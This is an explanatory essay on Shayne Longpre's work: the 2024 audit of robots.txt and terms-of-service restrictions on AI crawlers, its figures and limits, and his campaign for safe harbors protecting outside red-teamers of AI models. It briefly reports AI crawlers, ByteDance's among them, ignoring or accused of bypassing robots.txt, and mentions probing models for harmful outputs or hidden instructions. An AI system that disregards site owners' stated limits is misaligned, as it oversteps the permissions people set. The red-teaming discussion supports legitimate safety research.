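# Shayne Longpre's public advocacy on data transparency and AI research access

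## Longpre's work and the 2024 audit of website restrictions

Shayne Longpre is an AI researcher who studies the data behind AI systems and the rules on who may collect that data or test the finished products. He leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective that audits AI training datasets to establish where each came from, who made it and under what licence. The Federation of American Scientists says in its profile *Shayne Longpre* that the collective has more than 50 members. In papers, talks, interviews, an opinion article and posts as @ShayneRedford, he argues that websites are closing their data to automated collection, that AI companies restrict research on their products, and that both practices hurt academic and independent researchers more than large firms. He also summarises research on social media. For example, he pinned a Bluesky thread that summarises a study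 of 851,000 AI models and their downloads in four numbered trends, the last of which is a fall in transparency.

Longpre led the audit as a doctoral student at MIT. Before that, he did AI research at Google, Apple and Salesforce Research and earned a master's degree at Stanford, according to Stanford Law School's profile *Shayne Longpre*. He helped train several language models, including Bloom and Aya, so he knows from experience how model developers use web data. MIT Media Lab (2026), announcing his place on MIT Technology Review's list of innovators under 35, describes him as a recent graduate who now works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, though many online biographies still call him a PhD candidate. His current job is relevant when reading his earlier work because Anthropic runs one of the crawlers in the audit.

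### Crawlers, robots.txt and terms of service

Developers train language models on enormous quantities of text, most of it from the public web. A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and records their content. Search engines have long used crawlers, and AI developers now use them to gather training data. Some developers run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. Many also use data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008 and releases a new batch every month for anyone to download.

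A website owner who objects to crawling can say so in a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site that each may or may not visit. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example that allows Google's search crawler to go anywhere, bars two OpenAI crawlers from the whole site, and keeps every other crawler out of a single directory. The convention dates from the mid-1990s, when people worried that crawlers would overload servers. Compliance is voluntary, but crawler operators have had reasons to comply. The file helps them avoid useless pages, such as the endless pages an online calendar can generate, and polite crawlers give site owners less cause to fight back.

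A website owner can use robots.txt to specify which crawlers may visit, but not how they may use the content they collect. An owner who is happy to appear in search results but doesn't want the site's content used to train chatbots has to identify and list every AI crawler by name.

A website's terms of service are a legal agreement that sets the conditions for using its content. Because they are written in ordinary language, the owner can forbid commercial use, AI training, or using the content to build a competing service. Most crawlers ignore the terms because a program cannot easily act on legal prose, but the terms may still give the owner grounds for a lawsuit.

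### How the audit worked

In July 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative published *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), the study behind most of Longpre's claims about the web. It measured how robots.txt files and terms of service had changed on the websites that supply AI training data. Longpre, Robert Mahari, Ariel Lee and Campbell Lund led the 49-author team.

Longpre and colleagues examined the websites that training data came from, whereas earlier audits had mostly examined the finished datasets. They started with three popular training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which are all filtered versions of Common Crawl. C4 comes from one crawl in April 2019, RefinedWeb from crawls between 2008 and February 2023, and Dolma from crawls between May 2020 and June 2023. Each corpus draws on between about 16 million and 45 million web domains, too many to inspect, so the team took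 samples.

The team took the 2,000 domains that contribute the most text to each corpus, about 3,950 in total after overlaps, and called these the head sample. They then drew 10,000 domains at random from the roughly 10 million that appear in all three corpora. Together, the two samples make up the 14,000 domains mentioned in the paper's abstract. The team acknowledge that domains in all three corpora may well be more widely used, or better, than the average website, so the random sample may not represent the web as a whole.

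Longpre and his colleagues used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to collect monthly copies of each site's homepage, robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. Software sorted the rules by strictness. Paid annotators reviewed the whole head sample and 2,000 of the random domains by hand, recording details such as paywalls, advertising and the site's purpose.

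The audit measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a site with a lot of text weighs more than a site with a little. A token counts as restricted by robots.txt if its domain completely shuts out at least one crawler belonging to any of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. This rule is broad, because a newspaper that blocks only OpenAI has all its text counted as restricted, and OpenAI's crawlers were blocked much more often than most. The rule does not count sites that close only some of their pages.

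### Three percentages that are easy to confuse

The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from domains with a full robots.txt block rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% by April 2024. In the head sample, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the corpus. News sites account for much of this increase. Nearly 45% of the news text in the head sample was behind a full block by April 2024, compared with 3% a year earlier.

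Restrictions rose sharply right after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that site owners can put in robots.txt to keep their pages out of Google's AI training. The timing suggests that restrictions rose because owners now had specific names to block. Most of the sites that moved to a full block already had partial restrictions, so their owners had mostly paid attention to crawlers before.

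About 45% of the tokens in C4, and up to 55% across the three corpora, came from sites whose terms of service restrict the use of their data.

So the same study yields "5%", "over 25%" and "45%", and all three are correct. Imagine a corpus of 1,000 tokens, with 100 from a few very large websites and 900 from a great many small ones. (These numbers are invented to keep the sums easy.) Suppose that large sites holding 25 of the 100 tokens block an AI crawler in robots.txt, and that small sites holding 25 of the 900 do the same. Then:

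- 25 of 100 tokens from the large sites are behind a block, which is 25%.
- 50 of 1,000 tokens in the whole corpus are behind a block, which is 5%.
- If 450 of the 1,000 tokens come from sites whose terms forbid crawling or AI use, then 45% of the corpus is off limits according to the terms.

The example also shows why the figures shouldn't be added together, since the same site can have both kinds of restriction. At most 50 of the 450 tokens under restrictive terms can also be behind a robots.txt block. The other 400 or more are on sites whose terms forbid crawling but whose robots.txt files do not fully block any of the crawlers. The real figures for C4 imply the same mismatch, which Longpre and colleagues treat as one of their main findings. They attribute it more to bad tools than to hypocrisy, because robots.txt cannot express most of what site owners write in their terms.

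How alarming the study sounds depends heavily on which figure a reader sees first. The abstract reports full robots.txt restrictions on 5% of C4 and 28% of C4's most important sources, and terms-of-service restrictions on 45% of C4. The list of main findings gives "25%+" for the most important sources across all three corpora. MIT Media Lab's list of news about Longpre includes a summary without figures, which describes "a dramatic drop in content made available" to the collections used to build AI. That description fits the most important sources but overstates the restrictions on the corpora as a whole, where some 93–95% of the text had no full robots.txt block in April 2024.

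The 45% figure needs the most care because it is not mainly a product of the AI boom and its definition is inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues report that crawling restrictions in terms of service grew by 26–53% in relative terms over the final year, so roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of them were in place before that year. Terms that mention generative AI by name became common only in 2024. The methods section counts text under terms that rule out crawling or AI, but the findings use the looser phrase "a form of data use restriction", which could cover much more.

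The audit's headline figures are seldom quoted with their margins of error. It estimates that robots.txt restricts 5.0% of C4, give or take 1.5 percentage points, and that terms of service restrict 43.2%, give or take 15.2 points. For RefinedWeb, the terms-of-service estimate is 52.8%, give or take 30.3 points, a range from under a quarter of the corpus to over four-fifths. These estimates seem good enough to show that a large share of web text has restrictive terms attached, but too imprecise to rely on for an exact figure.

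Longpre and colleagues also treat the head sample as important beyond its size, calling its domains the most critical and actively maintained sources and at one point referring to their text as the "highest quality tokens". But they chose the domains by volume of text, without measuring quality. They do show that the head looks very different from the rest of the web. Half of the top 2,000 domains are news sites or periodicals, against about 5% of the random sample, and a quarter have paywalls, against fewer than 2%. So there is a decent case that edited, up-to-date and expensive writing is concentrated there, and that a model trained without it would know less about recent events. The audit did not test how much worse the model would be.

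### From a stated wish to a closed door

All of these figures describe website owners' stated preferences. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, which the team acknowledges by attaching the condition "if respected or enforced" to their predictions. When Longpre and colleagues call 5% of C4 restricted, they mean that 5% of its text came from sites whose rules now bar at least one of these crawlers. A rule written in 2024 does not remove pages that Common Crawl copied in April 2019, so any loss would affect future collections.

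Liu and colleagues tested crawlers on websites they had set up themselves. Most of the large AI companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, as did Common Crawl's. ByteDance's did not. The audit's numbers are therefore a reasonable guide to what compliant crawlers can no longer collect, but they are of little use for the others. They also don't capture blocking by technical means, for example through Cloudflare, a company that stands between websites and their visitors and can refuse traffic. A site that blocks crawlers this way might still have a robots.txt file that allows them.

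A website's robots.txt file also may not reflect the wishes of the people who wrote the site's content, since someone else often controls the file. By the audit's estimates, sites that mainly host user content supply about 28% of the tokens in C4 and nearly 40% in RefinedWeb. On a forum or blogging platform, the company sets the rules, even though users generally own the copyright in their posts. The company may block crawlers that its users don't mind or allow crawlers that they would refuse.

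Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once they learned what it was, many said they would like to use it against AI crawlers, though most did not trust AI companies to respect it. The absence of restrictions on an artist's site is therefore weak evidence of the artist's consent. Longpre and colleagues decline to treat the earlier absence of restrictions as consent. Their results are often described as a "decline in consent", which is slightly misleading because the number of owners who refused rose, but nobody knows how much consent there was to begin with.

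Some website owners who try to opt out of AI crawling block the wrong names, presumably without realising it. The team found that 4.5% of websites had blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler that the company documents.

The historical record is also incomplete. The Wayback Machine did not save every page every month, and the team left out domains that they could not retrieve. These gaps make some of the curves uneven and affect the data on terms of service more than the data on robots.txt. The team counted 80% of the domains in C4's head as having no terms of service page in 2016, and almost none by 2024. They warn that the 2016 figure may be somewhat high, because they could not distinguish terms that the archive never saved from terms that never existed. The long rise since 2016 may therefore be slightly overstated.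 The gaps cast much less doubt on the jump in robots.txt blocks after mid-2023, which is too large and sudden for missing pages to explain.

### The forecast and what happened next

Longpre and colleagues also forecast how restrictions would grow by April 2025. They used SARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series of measurements from its past values, its trend and any seasonal pattern. It does not account for lawsuits, licensing deals or new crawlers. They predicted that a further 2–4% of all tokens would come under a full robots.txt block within the year, along with a further 7–11% of tokens in the head sample. They expected terms-of-service restrictions to rise by 6–10 percentage points across the full corpora.

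The forecast implies that robots.txt would restrict around 7–11% of all tokens in April 2025, up from 5–7% a year earlier. That is slower growth than the 4–6 point rise over about a year before the forecast. The paper nonetheless concludes that the trend will "severely hamper" the practice of improving models by training them on more data. This conclusion follows only if the restricted text is much more valuable than its volume suggests, so the argument again depends on the head sample.

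Later evidence is broadly consistent with the audit's findings. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues published a study of websites that had stayed among the 100,000 most popular for two consecutive years. They found that robots.txt rules against AI crawlers surged at first and then increased slowly, with over 10% of the sites explicitly disallowing these crawlers. In the 2024 audit, 26.5% of the top 2,000 domains and 3.4% of the random sample had a restrictive robots.txt file. The later figure of just over 10%, for a broad set of popular sites, falls between the two, roughly as expected.

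The comparison is limited because Liu and colleagues counted all websites equally, while the forecast concerned tokens, and the biggest sites hold a disproportionate share of those. If a few large publishers changed their policies, the token figure could move by several points while the site count barely changed. The slow increase is therefore consistent with the forecast of a further 2–4%, but also with quite a few other figures.

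The same researchers noticed a smaller movement in the opposite direction, which would have been hard to predict from past restrictions. A growing minority of sites explicitly invite AI crawlers. Others removed earlier restrictions, and the researchers think this was probably because the owners had agreed to license their data to AI companies.

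## Why he says a closing web hurts researchers more than large companies

The audit measured how much of the web had closed to AI crawlers. Longpre also argues that the closures hurt researchers more than the large companies that provoked them. He made this case in October 2024 on *Tragedy of the (data) commons*, an episode of The Stack Overflow Podcast, with Robert Mahari, a computational law researcher who co-led the audit. He made it again in February 2025 in an MIT Technology Review article, *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*.

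The article begins by describing how many people depend on crawlers, which Longpre says now make up half of all internet traffic. Google uses them for its search engine, Amazon to set prices and Kayak to gather travel listings. Archivists, academics and journalists need them too. Website owners are fighting AI crawlers because they fear that AI products will displace them, a reaction Longpre calls understandable, but he objects that their defences also stop everyone else's crawlers.

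On the podcast he said that there are hundreds of AI crawlers, and that owners of small sites struggle to find out what each one is for and whether it would bring in readers or help a competitor. Many owners therefore try "to block just about everything". Researchers' crawlers reach a site by the same route as commercial ones, so a broad block stops both.

A large site such as Stack Overflow can sell licences to AI companies or pay technicians to separate the crawlers it wants from those it doesn't, but small creators can do neither. Mahari said that some AI companies can afford licences, while small firms and researchers find it harder to get access. Longpre concluded that researchers' access to data is "the first one that's going to go".

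In the article, Longpre adds that a licensing deal does not reopen a site to everyone else. The AI companies that pay for content want exclusivity, so publishers often keep other crawlers out even after signing. Cloudflare and startups such as TollBit and ScalePost now sell tools that detect, block or charge crawlers. He thinks human readers also lose out because they face more logins, subscription demands and captchas.

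### A small site's two options

Suppose a beekeeper publishes her hive records online. She wants people to find them through search engines and is happy for ecologists to study them, but she doesn't want AI companies to train on them. She can write her robots.txt file in two ways.

She can block AI crawlers by name and leave the site open to all others. Search engines, the Internet Archive and an ecologist's own crawler can then get in, but so can any AI crawler she hasn't heard of. She also has to decide whether to block Common Crawl, which would keep AI developers from getting her pages from its archive without visiting her site, but would also keep her pages from ecologists who use the archive.

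Or she can use the wildcard "*", which covers every crawler that the file doesn't mention separately:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /

User-agent: Googlebot
Allow: /
```

This file blocks all AI crawlers that obey it, including future ones, and allows Google's search crawler. It also blocks the Internet Archive, smaller search engines and the ecologist. The beekeeper can add more exceptions only for crawlers whose names she knows, and she is unlikely to know the name of a PhD student's crawler.

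Longpre and colleagues found that sites whose terms allow only non-commercial use often have a robots.txt file that blocks some or all crawling. This may keep out academics whom the owners never meant to exclude.

### Which crawlers websites block

The audit's figures for individual crawlers allow a rough test of the argument. The middle column below shows the share of text in C4's head sample that each crawler was fully blocked from in April 2024. The last column shows how often each crawler was blocked when at least one other organisation's crawler was.

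| Crawler | Text closed to it | Blocked when another is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 91.5% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 83.4% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 83.4% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% | 72.0% |
| Cohere | 4.9% | 52.3% |
| Meta | 4.1% | 52.2% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% | 32.3% |
| Google (search) | 1.0% | 17.1% |

Website owners seem to block organizations more for being well known than for being rich. In the table, websites closed eight times as much text to OpenAI, one of the richest AI developers, as to the Internet Archive, a nonprofit. That appears to contradict Longpre, but websites closed almost as little to Meta, which is also rich, as to the Archive.

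The restrictions on Common Crawl support his argument much better. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, yet websites closed as much text to it as to Anthropic and over three times as much as to Meta. OpenAI can buy a licence from a newspaper that blocks it, while a researcher who relies on Common Crawl usually can't.

The last column probably counts websites rather than volume of text, because Common Crawl lost only about half as much text as OpenAI and so could not reach 83.4% by volume. The column suggests that owners who block one AI company usually block Common Crawl too, but don't block the Internet Archive about two-thirds of the time.

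The figures give less support to the claim that owners block just about everything. A wildcard block with no exceptions would also shut out Google's search crawler and the Internet Archive. Unless many owners made a special exception for the Archive, blanket blocks covered at most about 3% of the text in C4's head. In the audit's random sample, which has far more small sites, only 3.4% of domains had a restrictive robots.txt file. A later study, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), found that 4.0% of the websites it examined barred Google's search crawler from the whole site. Longpre describes a real dilemma for small sites, but most had not responded with a blanket block in robots.txt. Some may have blocked crawlers by technical means, which these figures don't measure.

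### What researchers have lost

On the podcast, Longpre's evidence of harm was that he and his colleagues had "talked to many who are struggling with that". He didn't say how many, who they were or which projects had suffered. His team was well placed to hear such complaints, but a listener can't tell how common they are.

Web archives provide stronger evidence. In January 2026, Nieman Lab reported that USA Today Co., the Guardian and the New York Times had begun to shut out the Internet Archive because they feared AI companies would take their articles from its collections. By June, over 340 local news outlets were limiting its access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Sandlin (2026) cites a Forbes count of 23 major news sites that block the Archive's crawler in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*.

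These publishers are doing what Longpre described. They are closing a public archive because they don't trust a third party that might use it. Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026).

Researchers studying AI crawler restrictions have already had trouble getting archived data. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) used old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive to trace when major websites began to block AI crawlers, but they had to leave out the Guardian because they could not get its files. They don't explain why, so the newspaper may not have been responsible. Longpre's own audit relied on the same archive, and researchers will struggle to repeat it for sites that the Wayback Machine can no longer save.

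It is fairly clear from this evidence that researchers are losing material, but not how many studies they have delayed or dropped. The claim that they lose more than large companies therefore still rests on a judgement about who can find substitutes for that material.

### Exclusive deals and paid access

Some evidence supports Longpre's point about exclusivity. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* lists the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde as sites that allow OpenAI's crawlers and explicitly refuse others, and attributes this to licensing agreements. But the pattern doesn't prove that OpenAI asked for exclusivity, because a publisher that has sold its articles to one AI company has its own reason to refuse others until they pay too. Some deals also aren't exclusive. Ben Popper, who hosted the podcast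 for Stack Overflow, said his company had partnerships with both OpenAI and Google.

The publisher's motive makes little difference to a researcher with no budget. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* argues that a web full of paywalls and gatekeepers will concentrate power in the large technology companies that people want to restrain. That seems plausible for expensive news archives, though the effect depends on how much AI developers need the content.

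Mahari told The Stack Overflow Podcast that he has changed his mind about licensing pre-training data, the huge general collections on which developers first train a model. He used to oppose a licensing system because he thought only large companies could afford the fees, which would be bad for small firms and researchers. He then saw websites close off their content anyway when no licensing income was on offer. That left small firms and researchers about as badly off as they would have been with licences, and added paywalls for everyone else. He now wants creators to be able to state and enforce their preferences. Longpre did not say on the podcast whether he agrees.

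### The publishers' side

Publishers have good reason to block crawlers. They used to let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent them readers, but an AI product can answer a question without sending anyone. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 Americans in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared above the search results, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits. The figures are approximate because Pew reconstructed who saw a summary by running the searches again. Searches that trigger summaries may also differ from those that don't.

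Crawlers also cost websites money to serve. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that defends automated access to the web, accepts that AI bots strain websites and sometimes knock them offline. In an earlier article, EFF suggests that AI companies could get data from shared providers instead of each scraping every site. Common Crawl already does something like this, but publishers block it anyway. A shared copy reduces the load on their servers but doesn't bring back their readers.

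This shifts blame away from publishers, but it doesn't refute Longpre, who grants that they have reason to be alarmed. If a newspaper can't easily tell an ecologist from an AI company, it can reasonably put its own survival before the ecologist's access.

Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, so it restricts only those who choose to obey it. Longpre and colleagues note that publishers have accused several AI developers of bypassing it. A university researcher who needs ethics approval is probably less able than a company to ignore a website owner's wishes. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), a study of how startup websites treat AI crawlers, cites an earlier experiment in which compliance varied with the type of bot. Websites also have other defences, and Mahari said that people in the crawling business had told the team that access was getting much harder, even leaving robots.txt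 aside.

### How much a model loses by obeying

The best-supported objection is that AI developers can respect opt-outs with little loss in model performance. On the podcast, Longpre predicted that losing high-quality data would affect performance and perhaps factual accuracy. The audit did not test this prediction, but Fan and colleagues did.

They took FineWeb-Edu, a training set drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every page from sites that blocked at least one AI crawler on a list as of January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on 100 billion tokens from either the full set or the reduced set. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full set averaged 42.5% and the model trained on the reduced set averaged 42.8%.

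Next they removed 1,158 news publishers entirely, and the average was 42.6%. They think other websites fill the gap by republishing articles or reporting the same facts. After they removed the blocked sites, the share of documents with a long passage matching a New York Times page was still about three-quarters of what it had been.

The compliant model was worse with facts from tables and lists, and more easily misled by altered facts. The team also put the blocked medical pages back late in the training of a model that saw 1.7 trillion tokens in all. The model's score rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on a test of biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of health and science facts. I would not rely on differences this small. On one of the ten general tests, the compliant model scored more than five points higher, which is probably just noise.

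The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would lose more. Still, their results weaken Longpre's warning about performance. They also weaken the fear that only rich companies will be able to build good models, because a small developer who obeys every opt-out seems to give up little general knowledge. But the results don't address the problem for people who study the web itself. Someone researching how the New York Times covered an election needs the newspaper's own pages and can't use a blog that repeats the same facts instead.

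### Rules by use instead of by crawler

Longpre's remedy is to let website owners decide how others may use their pages instead of who may collect them. Longpre and colleagues give the examples of allowing only search engines, only non-commercial AI, or only AI that credits its sources. A website owner could then refuse AI training without knowing any crawler's name.

In September 2024 Longpre attended a workshop on this problem in Washington, where participants discussed the audit. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) records broad agreement that the current system serves nobody well. Several participants expected "collateral damage" to non-AI uses of crawling. At least one AI company was less worried about running short of data, and said there were "plenty of tokens available".

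The workshop also exposed a weakness in Longpre's proposal. A model can't set aside part of its training data depending on who is using it. A developer who wants to respect a rule such as "non-commercial only" must therefore leave the text out of a general-purpose model or train a separate one. Participants also thought a complicated set of categories would probably fail.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has since set up a working group called AI Preferences. It had not agreed on a standard by November 2026. The August draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses, AI training and search. The beekeeper could state her wishes as `train-ai=n, search=y`. A later draft has three categories, according to *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (日高, 2026), a Japanese guide for website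 owners.

The August draft helps researchers less than Longpre's proposal would. It has no category for research or archiving, and its definition of AI training makes no exception for academics who train a generative model to study it. The previous December, Keller and Thomson (2025) had listed research, scholarship and preservation among the priorities that could justify ignoring a preference. The August draft omits that list and leaves the question out of scope, so researchers can still make the argument but can no longer cite the draft in support.

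Meanwhile, the large companies have acted on their own. On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic, Longpre's current employer, submitted *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, which proposes a single robots.txt entry that websites can use to refuse AI training by all crawlers. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all plan to support it by 2027. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) points out that the proposal has no official status at the IETF but may become the standard in practice because of the companies backing it. She regrets that it has no matching entry for search.

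For the beekeeper, the new signal would replace a long list of names with a few lines. It would not reduce her server costs, because it governs how her pages are used, not whether crawlers may visit. Compliance is also voluntary, so a newspaper that blocks the Internet Archive because it distrusts AI companies would have to trust them to honour the signal, including for copies they find in archives.

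EFF objects to this whole line of work. In June 2026, EFF's Tori Noble argued that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries and give website owners a veto over lawful uses, including research and accessibility tools. EFF is even more worried about Web Bot Auth, a separate IETF group developing ways for crawlers to prove their identity cryptographically. Sites could use this proof to admit only approved crawlers and charge them for entry, which would exclude researchers, archivists and startups that can't pay.

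EFF and Longpre worry about the same people, but they disagree about what website owners will do with better tools. Longpre expects that owners who can refuse only AI training will stop blocking everyone else, while EFF expects them to use any new control to shut out more people. Publishers blocked the Internet Archive knowing that it was an archive, which gives EFF some reason for pessimism. But they did so to keep their articles from AI companies, and a training opt-out that they trusted would remove much of that motive.

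## The campaign to protect outside researchers who test AI systems

Longpre argues that AI companies that ban misuse of their models also ban the tests that would show how easy misuse is, much as websites that block AI companies also shut out researchers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) described this problem and asked companies to promise not to punish people who test their models responsibly.

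To test whether a chatbot will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask it for some. The company's usage policy forbids such requests, so the company can sue the researcher or suspend their account, which may also end their other projects. Much red teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for harmful behaviour so that someone can fix it, breaks usage policies in the same way.

To the team's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. The team withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe one case, that of co-author Reid Southen, an artist who tested whether Midjourney's image generator copies protected work. Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly without warning or explanation. In its terms, the company told users who knowingly infringe copyright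 and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

The paper gives no example of an AI company suing a good-faith tester. Its closest case is OpenAI's claim in court that the New York Times had hacked ChatGPT. The newspaper's lawyer told VentureBeat that the Times had simply used OpenAI's products to look for copies of its articles.

The evidence that researchers hold back comes from informal conversations among the team and their colleagues. They admit that this sample leaves out anyone the rules had already scared off. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk for the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2024, Longpre said that well-connected researchers test AI systems anyway, while "less elite folks" fear losing their accounts and perhaps their chances of a job at the companies. Longpre himself criticised Anthropic's terms and now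 works there, but he was better known than the people he was describing.

### Protection from lawsuits and from suspension

A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who follow stated rules. Longpre and his co-authors ask each company for two, one covering lawsuits and one covering account suspensions, because a promise not to sue doesn't help a researcher who has lost an account.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research under its published rules. It would waive the terms that forbid the research and treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists, avoid harming users, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise couldn't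 protect researchers from criminal prosecution. Some images are illegal to generate for any reason, and only governments can protect researchers who test whether a system will produce them.

At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider removing that power the most important change. Under their proposal, good faith would be judged after the research was done, and researchers would have to be able to justify their actions in court, regardless of their job titles.

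The technical safe harbor is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts. It is harder to design because the company has to decide while the tests are still running. One option is for universities or nonprofits to vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Another is an appeals process, which the team sketch roughly as follows:

1. The researcher registers the project, giving an affiliation, a timeline and the forbidden topics it will involve.
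2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. They can suspend an unregistered account at once.
3. For a registered account, staff check that it belongs to a recognised institution, that the violations match the plan and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account but should give the institution their reasons.
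5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

The third step fits badly with the aim of opening up research. The paper uses Southen's case to argue for the scheme, but he is the only one of its 23 authors listed without an institution, so the scheme might not have protected him.

### What the companies' policies said

The team compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024.

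| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for penalties | Allows appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security only, at its discretion | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security only, at its discretion | No | No | No |
| Cohere | None, but its policy allows adversarial tests | No | No | No |
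| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |

The paper is inconsistent about Google, which its text lists among the companies that offered some legal protection for security research. No company offered everything the team wanted. A researcher who found how to steal chatbot users' passwords had more protection than one who found that the chatbot gave racist advice.

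OpenAI is at the top partly because of the campaign. In late January 2024, after reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", though the team thought the scope was still unclear. The team also emailed the company to ask how its usage policy treated research and got no answer.

In March 2024 the campaigners published an open letter that asked for legal protection and fairer access. Over 350 people eventually signed it. According to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), the letter proposed that independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, partly to ease concern about "companies selecting their own evaluators". Longpre told VentureBeat that the idea of a safe harbor came from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which in 2022 had proposed one for social media research.

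The signatures show that many researchers wanted protection, but most companies had not granted it a year later. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief that Longpre co-wrote, concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Many of these developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The brief appears to rely on the 2024 comparison, so it provides little information about changes since then.

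### The request for a copyright exemption

Researchers also sought help from the US government. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. A group of academics joined security organisations in asking for a broader exemption that would also cover research on other harmful outputs. The academics' 2024 filing is under the name of Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the safe harbor paper. Longpre testified at the April 2024 hearing, where he called the distinction between generative and other AI "a little bit artificial".

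Opponents, including groups representing software makers and copyright owners, said the request was too broad and that contracts were the real obstacle. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register largely agreed with them about contracts and recommended denying the request. The Librarian adopted the final rules that October on the Register's recommendation.

The Register accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but she found that Section 1201 wasn't what stopped it. Someone who logs in with a valid password isn't circumventing the login system, even if they then break the terms of service. She also didn't think that limits on the number of requests, or a model's safeguards against harmful answers, control access to a copyrighted work in the sense the law requires. The companies run the models on their own servers and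 could shut researchers out even without Section 1201.

She cited the campaigners' own paper against them, which concedes that legal safe harbors "still do not prevent account suspensions" and names no project that anyone abandoned because of Section 1201. She also pointed out that Southen had finished his work despite the bans.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Register, agreed with most of her legal analysis but supported an exemption. It thought getting a model to reveal its hidden instructions could count as circumvention, and it gave more weight than she did to researchers' statements that the law deterred them.

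The refusal was only a partial defeat, because researchers now have the Copyright Office's written opinion that Section 1201 probably doesn't apply to the tests they described, though a court could disagree. The ruling weakens their claim that this law holds back research, but it supports Longpre's main complaint about terms of service and suspensions. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the office was taking no position on the policy and that Congress or other agencies might want to act.

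### Where to send a flaw

Researchers with full legal protection still have to work out whom to tell about a flaw. In March 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors, including people from Google and Microsoft, proposed a reporting system modelled on those used in software security. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company.

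In a FAR.AI talk with the same title as the paper, Longpre (2025) called the companies' internal testing teams "phenomenal" but said that they can't cover every use by about a billion people in dozens of languages. He described three kinds of evaluators: in-house teams (first party), people who work with a company by arrangement (second party), and outsiders with no such arrangement (third party). He wants all three, and he values the outsiders for their independence and range of expertise. But the rewards for outsiders are uneven. Google paid $12 million in a year to people who found security problems in its software, while people who find other kinds of AI flaws usually get nothing.

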